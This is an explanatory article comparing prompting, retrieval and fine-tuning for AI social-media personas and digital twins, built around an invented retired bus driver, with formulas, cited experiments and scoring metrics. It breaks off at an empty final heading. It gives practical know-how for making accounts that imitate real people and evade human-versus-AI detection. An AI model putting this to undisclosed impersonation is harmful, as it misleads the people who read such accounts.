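# Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning for social-media personas: how each changes an AI account or digital twin

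## AI accounts, digital twins and the three ways to customise a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. An AI account is a social-media account whose posts or replies come from a language model. A persona is the identity the model writes as, including its traits, opinions, knowledge and style. It can be invented or copied from a real person. A digital twin is a model set up to answer or write as a particular real person.

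An operator can give a model a persona in three ways. Prompting means writing instructions for the model. Retrieval, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means storing records and having software find the ones relevant to the current message, so the model can use them in its reply. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples, which changes the model itself.

Suppose an operator wants to run an account as an invented retired bus driver who posts about local politics. The driver is 67, worked the same town's routes for thirty years, and is furious about service cuts but relaxed about parking charges. With prompting, the operator describes the driver in a page of instructions, including a preference for short sentences and no hashtags, and has the account running the same afternoon. With retrieval, the operator also keeps a folder of council minutes, old timetables and the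 account's past posts, and software finds the relevant passages when somebody asks about the number 14 bus. With fine-tuning, the operator gathers several hundred posts in the driver's voice and trains the model on them until it writes that way without a description. An operator can use all three methods at once.

Accounts like this already exist. On X, users can ask @grok a question and the Grok chatbot replies publicly. Its developer, SpaceXAI, publishes the account's prompts, which contain its instructions, on the code-sharing site GitHub. On Instagram, creators can set up an AI "extension of themselves" to answer direct messages and story replies. According to Meta's *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024), the creator chooses which Instagram content the AI draws on, which topics it avoids and whom it answers, and the AI's replies are labelled.

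Advertisers also pay for personas that are not based on a real person, such as Aitana López, which a Barcelona agency runs. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), an agency usually starts from a character brief with a name, age, city and backstory, generates the pictures, and may leave captions and private replies to a language model. In December, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Facebook is changing its tag for such accounts from "AI creators" to "AI-generated Page".

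### How a language model produces a post

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The software repeats these steps until it has written a whole post. Since the choice of token usually involves some randomness, the same account can give two different answers to the same question.

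A persona reaches the reader as a shift in these odds. After the words "The council has cut the number 14", a model might favour the flat prose of a local newspaper. Put a description of an angry retired driver in front of the same words and a complaint becomes likelier. Two things fix the odds, and they can go into one expression:

p(next token | context; weights)

The weights are the numbers inside the model that turn the incoming text into probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. Once training ends, using the model does not change its weights.

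The context is all the text available to the model while it writes a reply: its instructions, the conversation so far, any records that retrieval has fetched, and the part of the reply already written. Its maximum length, called the context window, is often hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. A person's 5,000 posts of 30 words each come to 150,000 words, and an English token is only a little shorter than a word, so an operator could sometimes include the entire record.

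Most chatbots and AI accounts have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places at the top of the context every time, before the user's message. The user doesn't see it. For the bus driver, it would contain the page of biography and style notes. Jurafsky and Martin call what happens during prompting "in-context learning" and point out that it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing it picked up after the conversation ends. If the software fails to send the system prompt, the model no longer has the instructions it needs to write as the driver.

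Prompting and retrieval change the model's context, while fine-tuning either updates its original weights or trains a small added set of weights called an adapter.

The operator's choice of starting model also matters. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it continues a prompt without treating any of it as a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a plausible next line in a list of exercises. To make a model follow instructions, developers train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind the familiar chatbots.

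An instruction-tuned model will accept "write as a retired bus driver", but it already has a default character. Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the first stage of training teaches a model to imitate a huge range of people, since predicting a web forum means predicting the various people who post there. Later training then refines one character in particular, the helpful Assistant. The researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this idea explains. If the idea is roughly right, an operator who prompts for a grumpy driver is working against a courteous, thorough default, and some of the courtesy may survive. A base model has much less of a default to overcome, but it can't be relied on to follow the instruction, so the operator would have to supply a series of the driver's posts and let the model continue them.

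An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents the meaning of a word, a sentence or a whole post. Texts with similar meanings are placed close together, like nearby points on a map. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "sweet" lies closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried" or "soup". Retrieval software can use embeddings to match a question about "the price of a day ticket" with an old post about "fares going up", though the two share no words. Researchers also use them to measure how far a generated reply is in meaning from the one a real person wrote.

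### Invented personas, community personas and twins

Whether the bus-driver account succeeds depends on what it has to match. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, sorts personas into demographic groups, well-known characters and individual users. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps that division and names the typical problem with each: groups come out as stereotypes, characters do things that contradict the known facts about them, and fixed descriptions of real individuals become outdated as the people change. The retired driver, who is not a real person, a well-known character or a demographic group, fits none of these categories well. For social-media accounts, it is more useful to separate invented personas, community personas and twins.

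An invented persona has no real person to be checked against. A model writing as Socrates can draw on what its training text contained about him, and it can get him wrong. No training text describes this driver, so the account can mention a daughter in Leeds without error, but a post three weeks later saying she lives in Hull would be a mistake. The account can be judged only by the operator's brief, its own earlier posts, and whether readers find the driver believable.

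A community persona writes like a typical member of some group, such as the regulars of a town's transport forum. Its output can be compared with real posts, but no message has a single right answer, because the regulars disagree with one another. For *RedditPersona* (2026), Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums connected with urban well-being, sorted the users into communities in five different ways, and trained one adapter for each way of sorting. They checked, among other things, whether the output resembled real comments overall and whether a simple classifier could tell which community a comment was imitating.

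The two goals conflicted. Sorting users by forum gave a classifier score of 0.262, compared with about 0.1 for guessing among the ten communities, but the text had the weakest overall resemblance of the five to real comments. Sorting users by what they wrote about gave the best resemblance and the lowest classifier score, 0.132. Caricature could produce this pattern, since an exaggerated imitation is easy to recognise, but the experiment does not establish that as the cause.

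A community persona can also match a community's overall mix of attitudes but get its reactions to particular events wrong. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compared simulated and real reactions across 207 Reddit communities. Telling a model which community it was simulating brought the overall mix of attitudes much closer to the real one, especially for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of that gain disappeared for reactions to particular posts.

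A digital twin imitates a specific real person. It can be compared with what that person has already posted and what they post next, so it can be wrong in a way that an invented persona cannot. The terms vary between papers. *Who are you?* (2026), for instance, uses "persona" only for stand-ins for a section of the population, and "clone" or "digital twin" for an agent that impersonates a specific individual.

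Digital twins also exist outside social media. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, had an AI agent fed with podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. Its purpose was first to help with drafts and then to talk to the company's more than 1,000 employees.

A prompt alone can be enough to set up a digital twin of a social-media user. *TwinVoice* (2025), a set of tests for digital twins, uses a template that instructs the model to act as a specific user's twin. The template supplies that user's past replies, along with the messages they answered, and asks for a reply to a new message. Past posts, replies or answers used in this way are called the person's behavioural history. A prompt can instead use a persona description, such as a short biography.

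The information given to a digital twin affects what a test of it can prove. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a study in which twins wrote evaluations of a documentary as the people they modelled. One version of each twin had only questionnaire information from before the viewing, while a richer version also had some of the person's answers about the film. The richer version had therefore already received part of what it was trying to reproduce, so a good score for it means something different from a good score for the other version. To avoid this problem, researchers usually use held-out data, which are posts or answers they keep from the model and use only for the test.

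Twins and group personas are not interchangeable either. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that a researcher can combine individual twins into any group of interest but cannot break a group persona down into its members. If an account writes just like the transport forum, that doesn't show that the same model could write like any one of the forum's regulars.

### Five questions about the same account

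The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from a course on how developers train language models, ranks ways of changing a model's behaviour by effect and effort. Prompting ranks lowest, with the comment "Gets shockingly far, but not stable". Manipulating the model's internal activity as it runs comes next, and training ranks highest. This ranking is a sensible rule of thumb for a chatbot's manner, but for the bus driver, "effect" covers at least five things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

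Sounding right is a matter of style, which includes length, spelling, slang and temper. Readers can judge style without knowing the person, so it is the easiest of the five to check, but it is also the most likely to fool them.

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text that looks like a social-media comment from text that reproduces the patterns of the actual user. In one example, someone posts a complaint about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user answered with a laughing emoji and "Story of my life." A prompted model produced "That is annoying." A fine-tuned version of the same model produced "You should be grateful you have a job." All three would pass unnoticed on X, but the fine-tuned model's reply takes the opposite side from the real user's. Its embedding distance from the real reply was 0.58 on a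 scale of 0 to 2, against 0.22 for the prompted model's reply. This is one hand-picked case, and the fine-tuned model came closer in the other four that the paper prints.

A twin can be right most of the time without capturing anything about its person, so it's worth also checking whether it differs from other people's twins. Suppose 80 of 100 residents oppose the bus cuts. If all 100 twins oppose the cuts, 80 of them are correct, but nobody could learn from them which residents hold which view, and no twin represents the 20 supporters. These twins lack individual fidelity, which is how well a twin captures what sets its person apart. Researchers often test for it with a rank-order correlation, which is high when the twins' answers rank people from most to least opposed in the same order as the people's own answers do.

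Another question is whether *the persona stays the same* over a long argument in the replies, or from one month to the next. Lin and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, write that models with a persona assigned by prompt often contradict their own earlier statements, change in tone and gradually drop the role. This is usually called persona drift. The operator of an invented driver nearly always wants steadiness, but a twin also has to change when the real person does. If the real driver comes round to the new timetable, a twin that goes on denouncing it is consistent but wrong about the driver's view.

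Customising a model can also change behaviour the operator didn't mean to change. This is mostly a concern with fine-tuning, because a prompt stops having any effect once the operator removes it, while altered weights are in use whatever the topic. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as was true in the late nineteenth century. Their explanation is that training a model on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other respects as well. An operator who fine-tunes a model on several hundred posts by an irritable bus driver may want only the irritability about buses, but the model's answers on other subjects, such as vaccines, may change too and are worth checking.

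## How prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning each change what the model writes

A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, one after another. Call the reply y, the incoming message x, the rest of the context c and the weights θ. Then

p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Somebody else writes x, so an operator who wants the retired bus driver to post differently can change only c and θ. Prompting sets c in advance. Retrieval makes c depend on x, so a question about fares brings different records into the context than a question about parking does. Fine-tuning changes θ.

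The same material can often go into either the model's context or its weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes giving a model the same records either in its context, with its original weights unchanged, or through training, with the context left empty. Anyone building a digital twin from 500 old posts faces this choice, since the posts could serve as prompt examples, a searchable store or training data.

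### Descriptions, examples and rules in a prompt

A persona description lists attributes, and the model has to infer how someone with those attributes would post. "Retired, 67, thirty years on the town's buses" includes no example of the driver's writing, so the model relies on what its training associated with such people, including stereotypes. If the driver is calm about parking charges but the description doesn't say so, the account will probably rage about them anyway, as a generic angry pensioner would.

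With example posts, the model instead gets the person's writing and has to infer the attributes. Schwager and colleagues call this implicit conditioning, and they call stating the attributes explicit conditioning. For the implicit version, they gave the model up to 30 of a person's earlier exchanges, formatted as previous chat turns, as if the model had written the person's replies. For the explicit version, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, read the person's comments and wrote a short profile covering basic facts, language, worldview and behaviour. The profile adds no facts, because it summarises comments that the implicit version contains in full. Any advantage it had would have to come from the larger model's skill at interpreting those comments.

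Rules can set limits that example posts can't show. If thirty posts have no hashtags, the driver may only have had no use for them, so the model can't tell from the posts whether hashtags are forbidden. No number of posts will show which subjects the account must refuse to discuss.

It may seem odd that examples work at all, given that the weights stay fixed. Part of the answer is that predicting text rewards a model for continuing patterns. If four posts in a row start without a capital letter, a lower-case start becomes likelier in the fifth. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a more exact account. A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention mixes information from the context into the vector (list of numbers) for the current token, and a layer with a weight matrix W then processes that vector. Let a be the vector when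 the example posts are missing and a + δ the vector when they are present. The layer produces the same result if one deletes the posts and replaces W with

W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying this matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, which equals W(a + δ). Text in the context therefore acts like a small change to the weights that lasts for one token. The computer never calculates or stores the changed matrix, and full-sized models need an extra correction term besides. The result also holds for any text whatever, including a useless prompt. It explains how a prompt can stand in for training, but doesn't predict how well a particular prompt will do so.

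Prompting is sensitive to wording. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages by both methods, so that the symbols could be changed while the grammar stayed the same. Learning from examples in the prompt was more sensitive to the choice of symbols than fine-tuning was. Artificial languages are very different from social-media posts, but the result suggests that two descriptions of the driver with the same content but different wording could produce noticeably different accounts.

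### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

The method takes its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a question-answering model to Wikipedia. They split the articles into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. When a question came in, an encoder turned it into an embedding as well, and search software found the passages that matched it best, usually five or ten. The model then read each passage alongside the question. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer was

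p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p_θ(y | x, z)

where z runs over the retrieved passages. An answer scores well if a closely matching passage makes it likely.

Most current systems put all the retrieved records into one context instead of using the weighted sum. They often skip the fine-tuning too. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned both the question encoder and the model that wrote the answers, whereas *Less Is Personal* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-9B up to 20 of a user's records without changing the model's weights.

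The bus driver's operator would start by splitting the folder into records. A post is short enough to be one record, but council minutes need cutting up, and a careless cut can separate a proposal from the sentence saying that the committee rejected it. Software then computes an embedding for each record and, when a message arrives, for the message. To compare the two it usually takes the cosine similarity:

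cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no overlap. Schwager and colleagues compared replies by embedding distance, which is one minus this score.

Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, measuring how much a text is about fares, route 14 and parking. The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such clear meanings. Someone asks the account, "What's a day ticket on the 14 these days?" The question's embedding is (4, 3, 0), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5. The driver has three old posts on file.

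| Old post | Embedding | Product with the message | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024: "Day ticket on the 14 is £4.20 now. Used to get you to the coast." | (3, 4, 0) | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Last month: "Fares up Monday. A fiver for the day." | (1, 0, 0) | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.80 |
| Last week: "Parking's gone up 20p. I'll live." | (3, 0, 4) | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 | 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48 |

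If the software inserts only the best-matching post, the account tells a passenger that the ticket costs £4.20 when it now costs £5. This happens because cosine similarity measures shared subject matter and doesn't account for whether a record is still true. Inserting the top two posts gives the model both prices, and it can pick the newer one if the operator stored the dates.

Retrieving the wrong record can make the account give a wrong opinion as easily as a wrong fact. Suppose a neighbour writes, "So what do you make of the new charges?", meaning the fares, and the software retrieves the driver's post about parking. The account then shrugs off a fare rise that should infuriate the driver. The reply would still sound like the driver because its wording comes from the driver's own post, so a reader judging by style wouldn't notice the mistake.

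When the store has nothing relevant, the software still returns the nearest records unless the operator sets a minimum score, and the model has to draw on its weights. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their model was still right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions. Drawing on the weights can help with public facts, but the model can only invent the name of the driver's daughter.

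Fetching more records lowers the chance of missing the right one. In 71% of cases in a fact-checking test by Lewis and colleagues, the top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90% at least one of the top ten passages did. But fetching more records also brings in more irrelevant ones and gives the model a longer context to process.

Operators can also rank records in other ways. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) compares keyword matching, recency, embeddings and a ranking that merges several of these. Keyword matching is an older method, but it slightly beat trained embeddings on the same fact-checking test, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims were full of names. It may also suit posts about buses, which are full of route numbers and street names. Ranking by recency alone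 would have worked badly in the example above, since it puts the parking post first.

These rankings all select posts on the same subject rather than posts typical of how the person writes, so any help with style is incidental. *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples* (2025) tries to fix this by adding to the prompt both features of the author's writing and contrasting examples by other people.

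### How fine-tuning changes the weights

For supervised fine-tuning, the operator collects pairs consisting of a message xᵢ and the reply yᵢ that the person actually wrote. Training then reduces a number called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, cᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

The inner sum runs over the tokens in a reply, and the outer sum runs over all the replies. Suppose that one of the driver's posts begins with "Shambles", that this is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.05. It adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the total, makes a small adjustment and repeats. Once the probability of "Shambles" has risen to 0.40, the token adds only 0.92. The loss falls only when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens the driver used, and the formula has no term for character,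 accuracy or beliefs.

What the model learns depends on which tokens the loss sum includes. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains a model to turn AI-edited text back into a particular user's style, and it counts only the words the user wrote. The machine-written input stays in the context, but including it in the loss would also teach the model to produce the style it should remove. Schwager and colleagues instead trained on complete sequences of instructions, other people's posts and the user's replies, so their models were also trained to predict what other people had posted.

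Preference optimisation uses comparisons. The operator supplies two replies to the same message, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). For "fares are up again", the preferred reply might be "A fiver to stand next to a broken heater", and the rejected one "I completely understand your frustration!" One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ( β [ log p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) − log p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

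Here p_ref is the model before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the new model to the old one. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative likelihood under p_ref. This lets the operator push directly against the helpful-assistant manner, which supervised training on good examples addresses only indirectly. The result depends heavily on who chooses the preferred replies. If readers pick the ones they enjoy more, the account becomes more entertaining but not necessarily more like the real person.

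Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so most people who fine-tune personas train an adapter. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

A and B are two thin matrices. A turns the layer's input into r numbers, where r is the rank, and B turns those numbers back into a full-length output. α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model writes exactly as it did before.

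For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives LoRA's count as the rank multiplied by the sum of the two dimensions. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in the full matrix. LoRA saves the most storage for an operator with many personas. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 customised versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take up about 35 terabytes as complete models, but 354 gigabytes as one shared model with 100 adapters.

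In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues further reduced the hardware needed for fine-tuning. They stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 possible values, and trained the adapter at the normal 16 bits. This let them fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, where the ordinary method needed more than 780 gigabytes. They also found that 9,000 well-chosen conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection, which is encouraging for anyone whose persona has only a few hundred posts.

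LoRA loses little quality at this scale. In the experiments for Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, it did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It uses about 67% as much computation, according to Hugging Face's guide to repeating the experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines Lab got clearly better results by including the other layers, even with about the same number of trained values. The *RedditPersona* adapters built by Ghaffari and colleagues (rank 16, α = 32) cover only the attention matrices, so their results may understate what training on a community's comments can do.

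A single persona is unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity. Judging by Thinking Machines Lab's counts, a rank-16 adapter on every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million trained parameters, while five hundred posts of 30 words come to roughly 20,000 tokens. So the greater risk is that the model memorises the driver's favourite phrases and repeats them.

LoRA's correction resembles the temporary weight change in the analysis by Dherin and colleagues, except that LoRA's matrices stay the same for every message. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested how much this matters. It measured how four examples in the prompt shifted a model's internal state on 40 test questions, averaged the shifts, and then applied only the average. On tasks it calls transformations, the average alone kept 46% of the examples' benefit, while the average shift from a rank-8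 LoRA trained on 160 answers kept 89% of the LoRA's benefit. On tasks about traits the gap was smaller, 64% against 87%, and the margins of error overlapped. The two methods used different amounts of data, so this is a comparison of typical uses, but it suggests that an adapter shifts the model's internal state in much the same way whatever the message, whereas the effect of examples varies more from one message to the next.

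### One person, a community or everyone

"We fine-tuned a model on social-media users" can describe three quite different things.

An operator can train a separate adapter for each person, as *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) does with a method called OPPU. Each adapter adds to the shared model only what it learns from that person's records, which may be few.

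Training on a community gives the model more text but blurs the differences between its members. Ghaffari and colleagues trained one adapter on ten communities at a time and named the relevant community in the system prompt. Their method needs the prompt as well as the new weights, because only the name indicates which community the model should imitate.

Pooled training uses data from many users to train one model. Schwager and colleagues trained each model on 3,800 people and tested it on 650 others, so the model could not have learned anything about those 650 from training. It could learn to read a person's past replies and continue in a similar way, but everything specific to that person had to come from the context. A good result from such a model is evidence about pooled training combined with a behavioural history. It doesn't show how well a personal adapter would do.

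Much of what a personal adapter learns is shared with other users' adapters. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained adapters separately for many users and looked for common patterns. They found that 32 directions of change, learned from one group of users, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with less than 1% for random directions. On tweet paraphrasing, pooled training raised a word-overlap score from 0.131 to 0.520, and adding a private adapter raised it only to 0.564. The private part may still matter most for a digital twin, because what sets a person apart is missing from other people's adapters.

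Sui and colleagues use this overlap by learning a shared bank of adjustments from many users, then fitting just eight numbers to each new person, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapter they tested. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach by placing a short list of personal settings, z, between LoRA's two matrices, so the correction becomes B diag(z) A. Software estimates z from a few of the person's interactions, so a new user needs no training run. Both designs assume that people differ mainly in how they combine common traits, which may not hold for someone with a very unusual way of writing.

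### What each method should do well

The mechanisms suggest some predictions, though none of them is a finding.

| | Prompting | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the persona | Good for as many as the prompt holds | Good when the search finds the record | Unreliable |
| Style | Fair from a description, better from examples | Depends on which posts come up | Good |
| Opinions | Good on subjects the prompt mentions | Good on subjects in the records | Uncertain |
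| Recent events | Good once somebody edits the prompt | Good once somebody adds a record | Poor until retraining |
| Persistence | Weaker in long conversations | Varies from message to message | Good |

Much of this agrees with the usual industry advice. *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, recommends retrieval where current and accurate information matters most, and fine-tuning where a model must do one thing very well. It includes no measurements.

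The case against fine-tuning for facts has some experimental support. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on invented facts they could not have seen before, supplied either in the context or through training. Models sometimes drew conclusions from facts in the context that they failed to draw after training on the same facts. For example, a model trained on the driver's posts might repeat "my Karen's in Leeds" word for word but give the wrong answer when asked which city the driver's daughter lives in. Having a model write out such inferences beforehand and adding them to the training data partly fixed the problem.

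Fine-tuning suits style because every training post has a length, a tone and some punctuation, so the model can learn about all three from each example. Training on these posts pushes the model's writing constantly in one direction, which is roughly what a steady style requires. Examples in the prompt should achieve much of the same effect, but they take up space in every context.

Opinions are harder to learn than style because getting them wrong can add little to the loss. If the model has the right style for the post "I'm against the new timetable" but is split evenly between "for" and "against", that one token adds 0.69 to the loss. In the earlier example, learning to open with "Shambles" reduced the loss by about 2.1. Training can therefore lower the loss substantially by teaching the model the driver's vocabulary without teaching it the driver's position. Schwager and colleagues saw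 a version of this in Luxembourgish, where fine-tuned models matched the length of real comments better but moved further from their meaning. With enough posts on one subject, the model should learn the position too. But 500 posts may include only two about the timetable, and it makes more sense to use retrieval to find those.

None of the methods works well on a subject the person has never mentioned. Given a description, the model may guess from a stereotype. Retrieval returns the nearest old post, and an adapter produces whatever its training associated with the driver's voice.

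The table's last row depends on the length of the conversation. As the exchange grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context, and some researchers think models pay less attention to it as a result. An adapter applies at the same strength to every reply.

### Inspecting, correcting and deleting

A prompt is the easiest part of a persona to check, because anyone with access can read it and change a line. Reading it doesn't reveal which line caused a bad reply, but the operator can delete one and run the model again. *When Thoughts Become Memory* turns this into a measurement. Let ℓ be the negative log-probability of a text, so that a lower number means a better prediction. The value of the records D for predicting a reply Q is then

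gain = ℓ(Q) − ℓ(Q | D)

and the value of one record is the drop in this gain when somebody takes the record out. An operator could use it to find out whether the paragraph on parking charges is doing anything.

Records in a store are just as readable. Lewis and colleagues noted that people can read and rewrite their system's memory, while a model's weights are hard to interpret or revise. They tested the system on 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. They did not retrain the model between tests, so replacing the records was enough to update its answers.

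Deleting a record from a store is simple only if no copies of its information remain. Suppose the account has already repeated the wrong day-ticket price, £4.20, from a 2024 post, and the software saves the account's own posts for later use. Deleting the 2024 post leaves the price in the newer one, where retrieval will find it. Similarly, if a model wrote a twin's biography from 30 posts and the real person later deletes one, the biography may still contain information from that post.

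A trained model is harder to correct. The operator can read the training posts, but each post changed many of the adapter's numbers, and no number can be traced to a single post. Hu and colleagues note that software can subtract BA to recover the original weights, but this removes the whole persona, so it doesn't help someone who wants to remove one post. The dependable solution is to train a new adapter without the post, which takes little compute for one person's few hundred posts but much more when the post was one of millions in a pooled model. Extra training that teaches the model to stop saying something may hide the post's influence without removing it.

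Designs with shared parts fall in between on ease of deletion. In the system by Sui and colleagues, a new user's history isn't used to train the shared bank, so deleting that history and the user's eight personal numbers removes the person completely. People whose records trained the bank can't be removed this way.

### Using the methods together

Since the three methods act on different parts of the formula, an operator can apply them all at once:

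p_θ′(y | x, c₀, c(x))

Here θ′ is the fine-tuned weights, c₀ the fixed prompt and c(x) the retrieved records. For the bus driver, a sensible division would put the voice in an adapter, the fares and past statements in a retrieval store, and the biography and rules in the system prompt. This makes each item easiest to maintain. For example, the new fare can be added as one record without changing the adapter.

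The gains from each method don't simply add together when the methods are combined. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* reports that, averaged over seven tasks, combining OPPU's personal adapters with retrieval improved results by 1.93% over the adapters alone and by 2.48% over retrieval alone. Both methods drew on the same person's history, so much of the information they supplied overlapped. A combination should help more when the methods supply different information, as in the division above.

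Training can also interfere with a model's use of its context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models with examples in the context and varied how closely those examples resembled the case at hand. When all the examples were similar, the models later handled irrelevant ones less well. Models trained with random examples tended to rely on their weights. A mixture of similar and dissimilar examples worked best, preserving the ability to use both context and weights without teaching the models to copy. The bus driver's training data should therefore include some cases where retrieval fetched the wrong post. Otherwise the model may learn to repeat whatever the search returns.

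*PrLM* (2025) directly trains a model to use retrieved records. The model reasons about the user's history before it answers, and a second model rewards answers that fit the user's preferences. This training raised scores whether the records came from keyword search or from more elaborate retrievers, so the quality of the answers depends on how well the model uses the records as well as on how good the search is.

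When a system combines several components, it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) adds one component at a time: a persona description, then ten of the user's replies, then retrieved posts, and finally fine-tuning. Each step shows what a component adds to the ones before it. Because fine-tuning comes last, a small effect at that step would not mean that fine-tuning is weak by itself.

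## Experiments that compare generated posts with what real users wrote

Researchers can test prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning by taking a message that a real user answered, hiding the answer, having a model write one as that user, and comparing the two. The results on fine-tuning look contradictory. It made the largest difference in one experiment, had mixed effects in another and did almost nothing in a third.

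### How researchers score a generated reply

Suppose a real bus driver answered a post about fares with "A fiver for the day is robbery." One model writes "A fiver for the day is reasonable" and another writes "Daylight robbery, these fares."

ROUGE-1 measures shared words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the generated reply + words in the real reply)

"A fiver for the day is reasonable" has the opposite opinion to the real reply but shares six words with it, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. "Daylight robbery, these fares" has the same opinion as the real reply but scores only 2/11, or 0.18, because they have one word in common.

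BLEU measures shared phrases:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the generated reply's words that also occur in the real one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor b penalizes replies that are too short. The "reasonable" reply scores 0.81. The "daylight robbery" reply scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the real one. The length ratio is the length of the generated text divided by the length of the real text, so 1 is ideal.

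Embedding distance compares meanings, so it should give "Daylight robbery" a better score. It isn't a dependable test of opinion either, because two opposite remarks about bus fares can score as similar just by sharing a topic.

To measure detectability, researchers collect equal numbers of generated and human posts, train a classifier to separate them, and report its accuracy on posts it has not seen. Guessing would give 50%. This score does not use the hidden reply, so an account could reach the ideal 50% while writing like a different person from the one it should imitate.

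### Adding one component at a time

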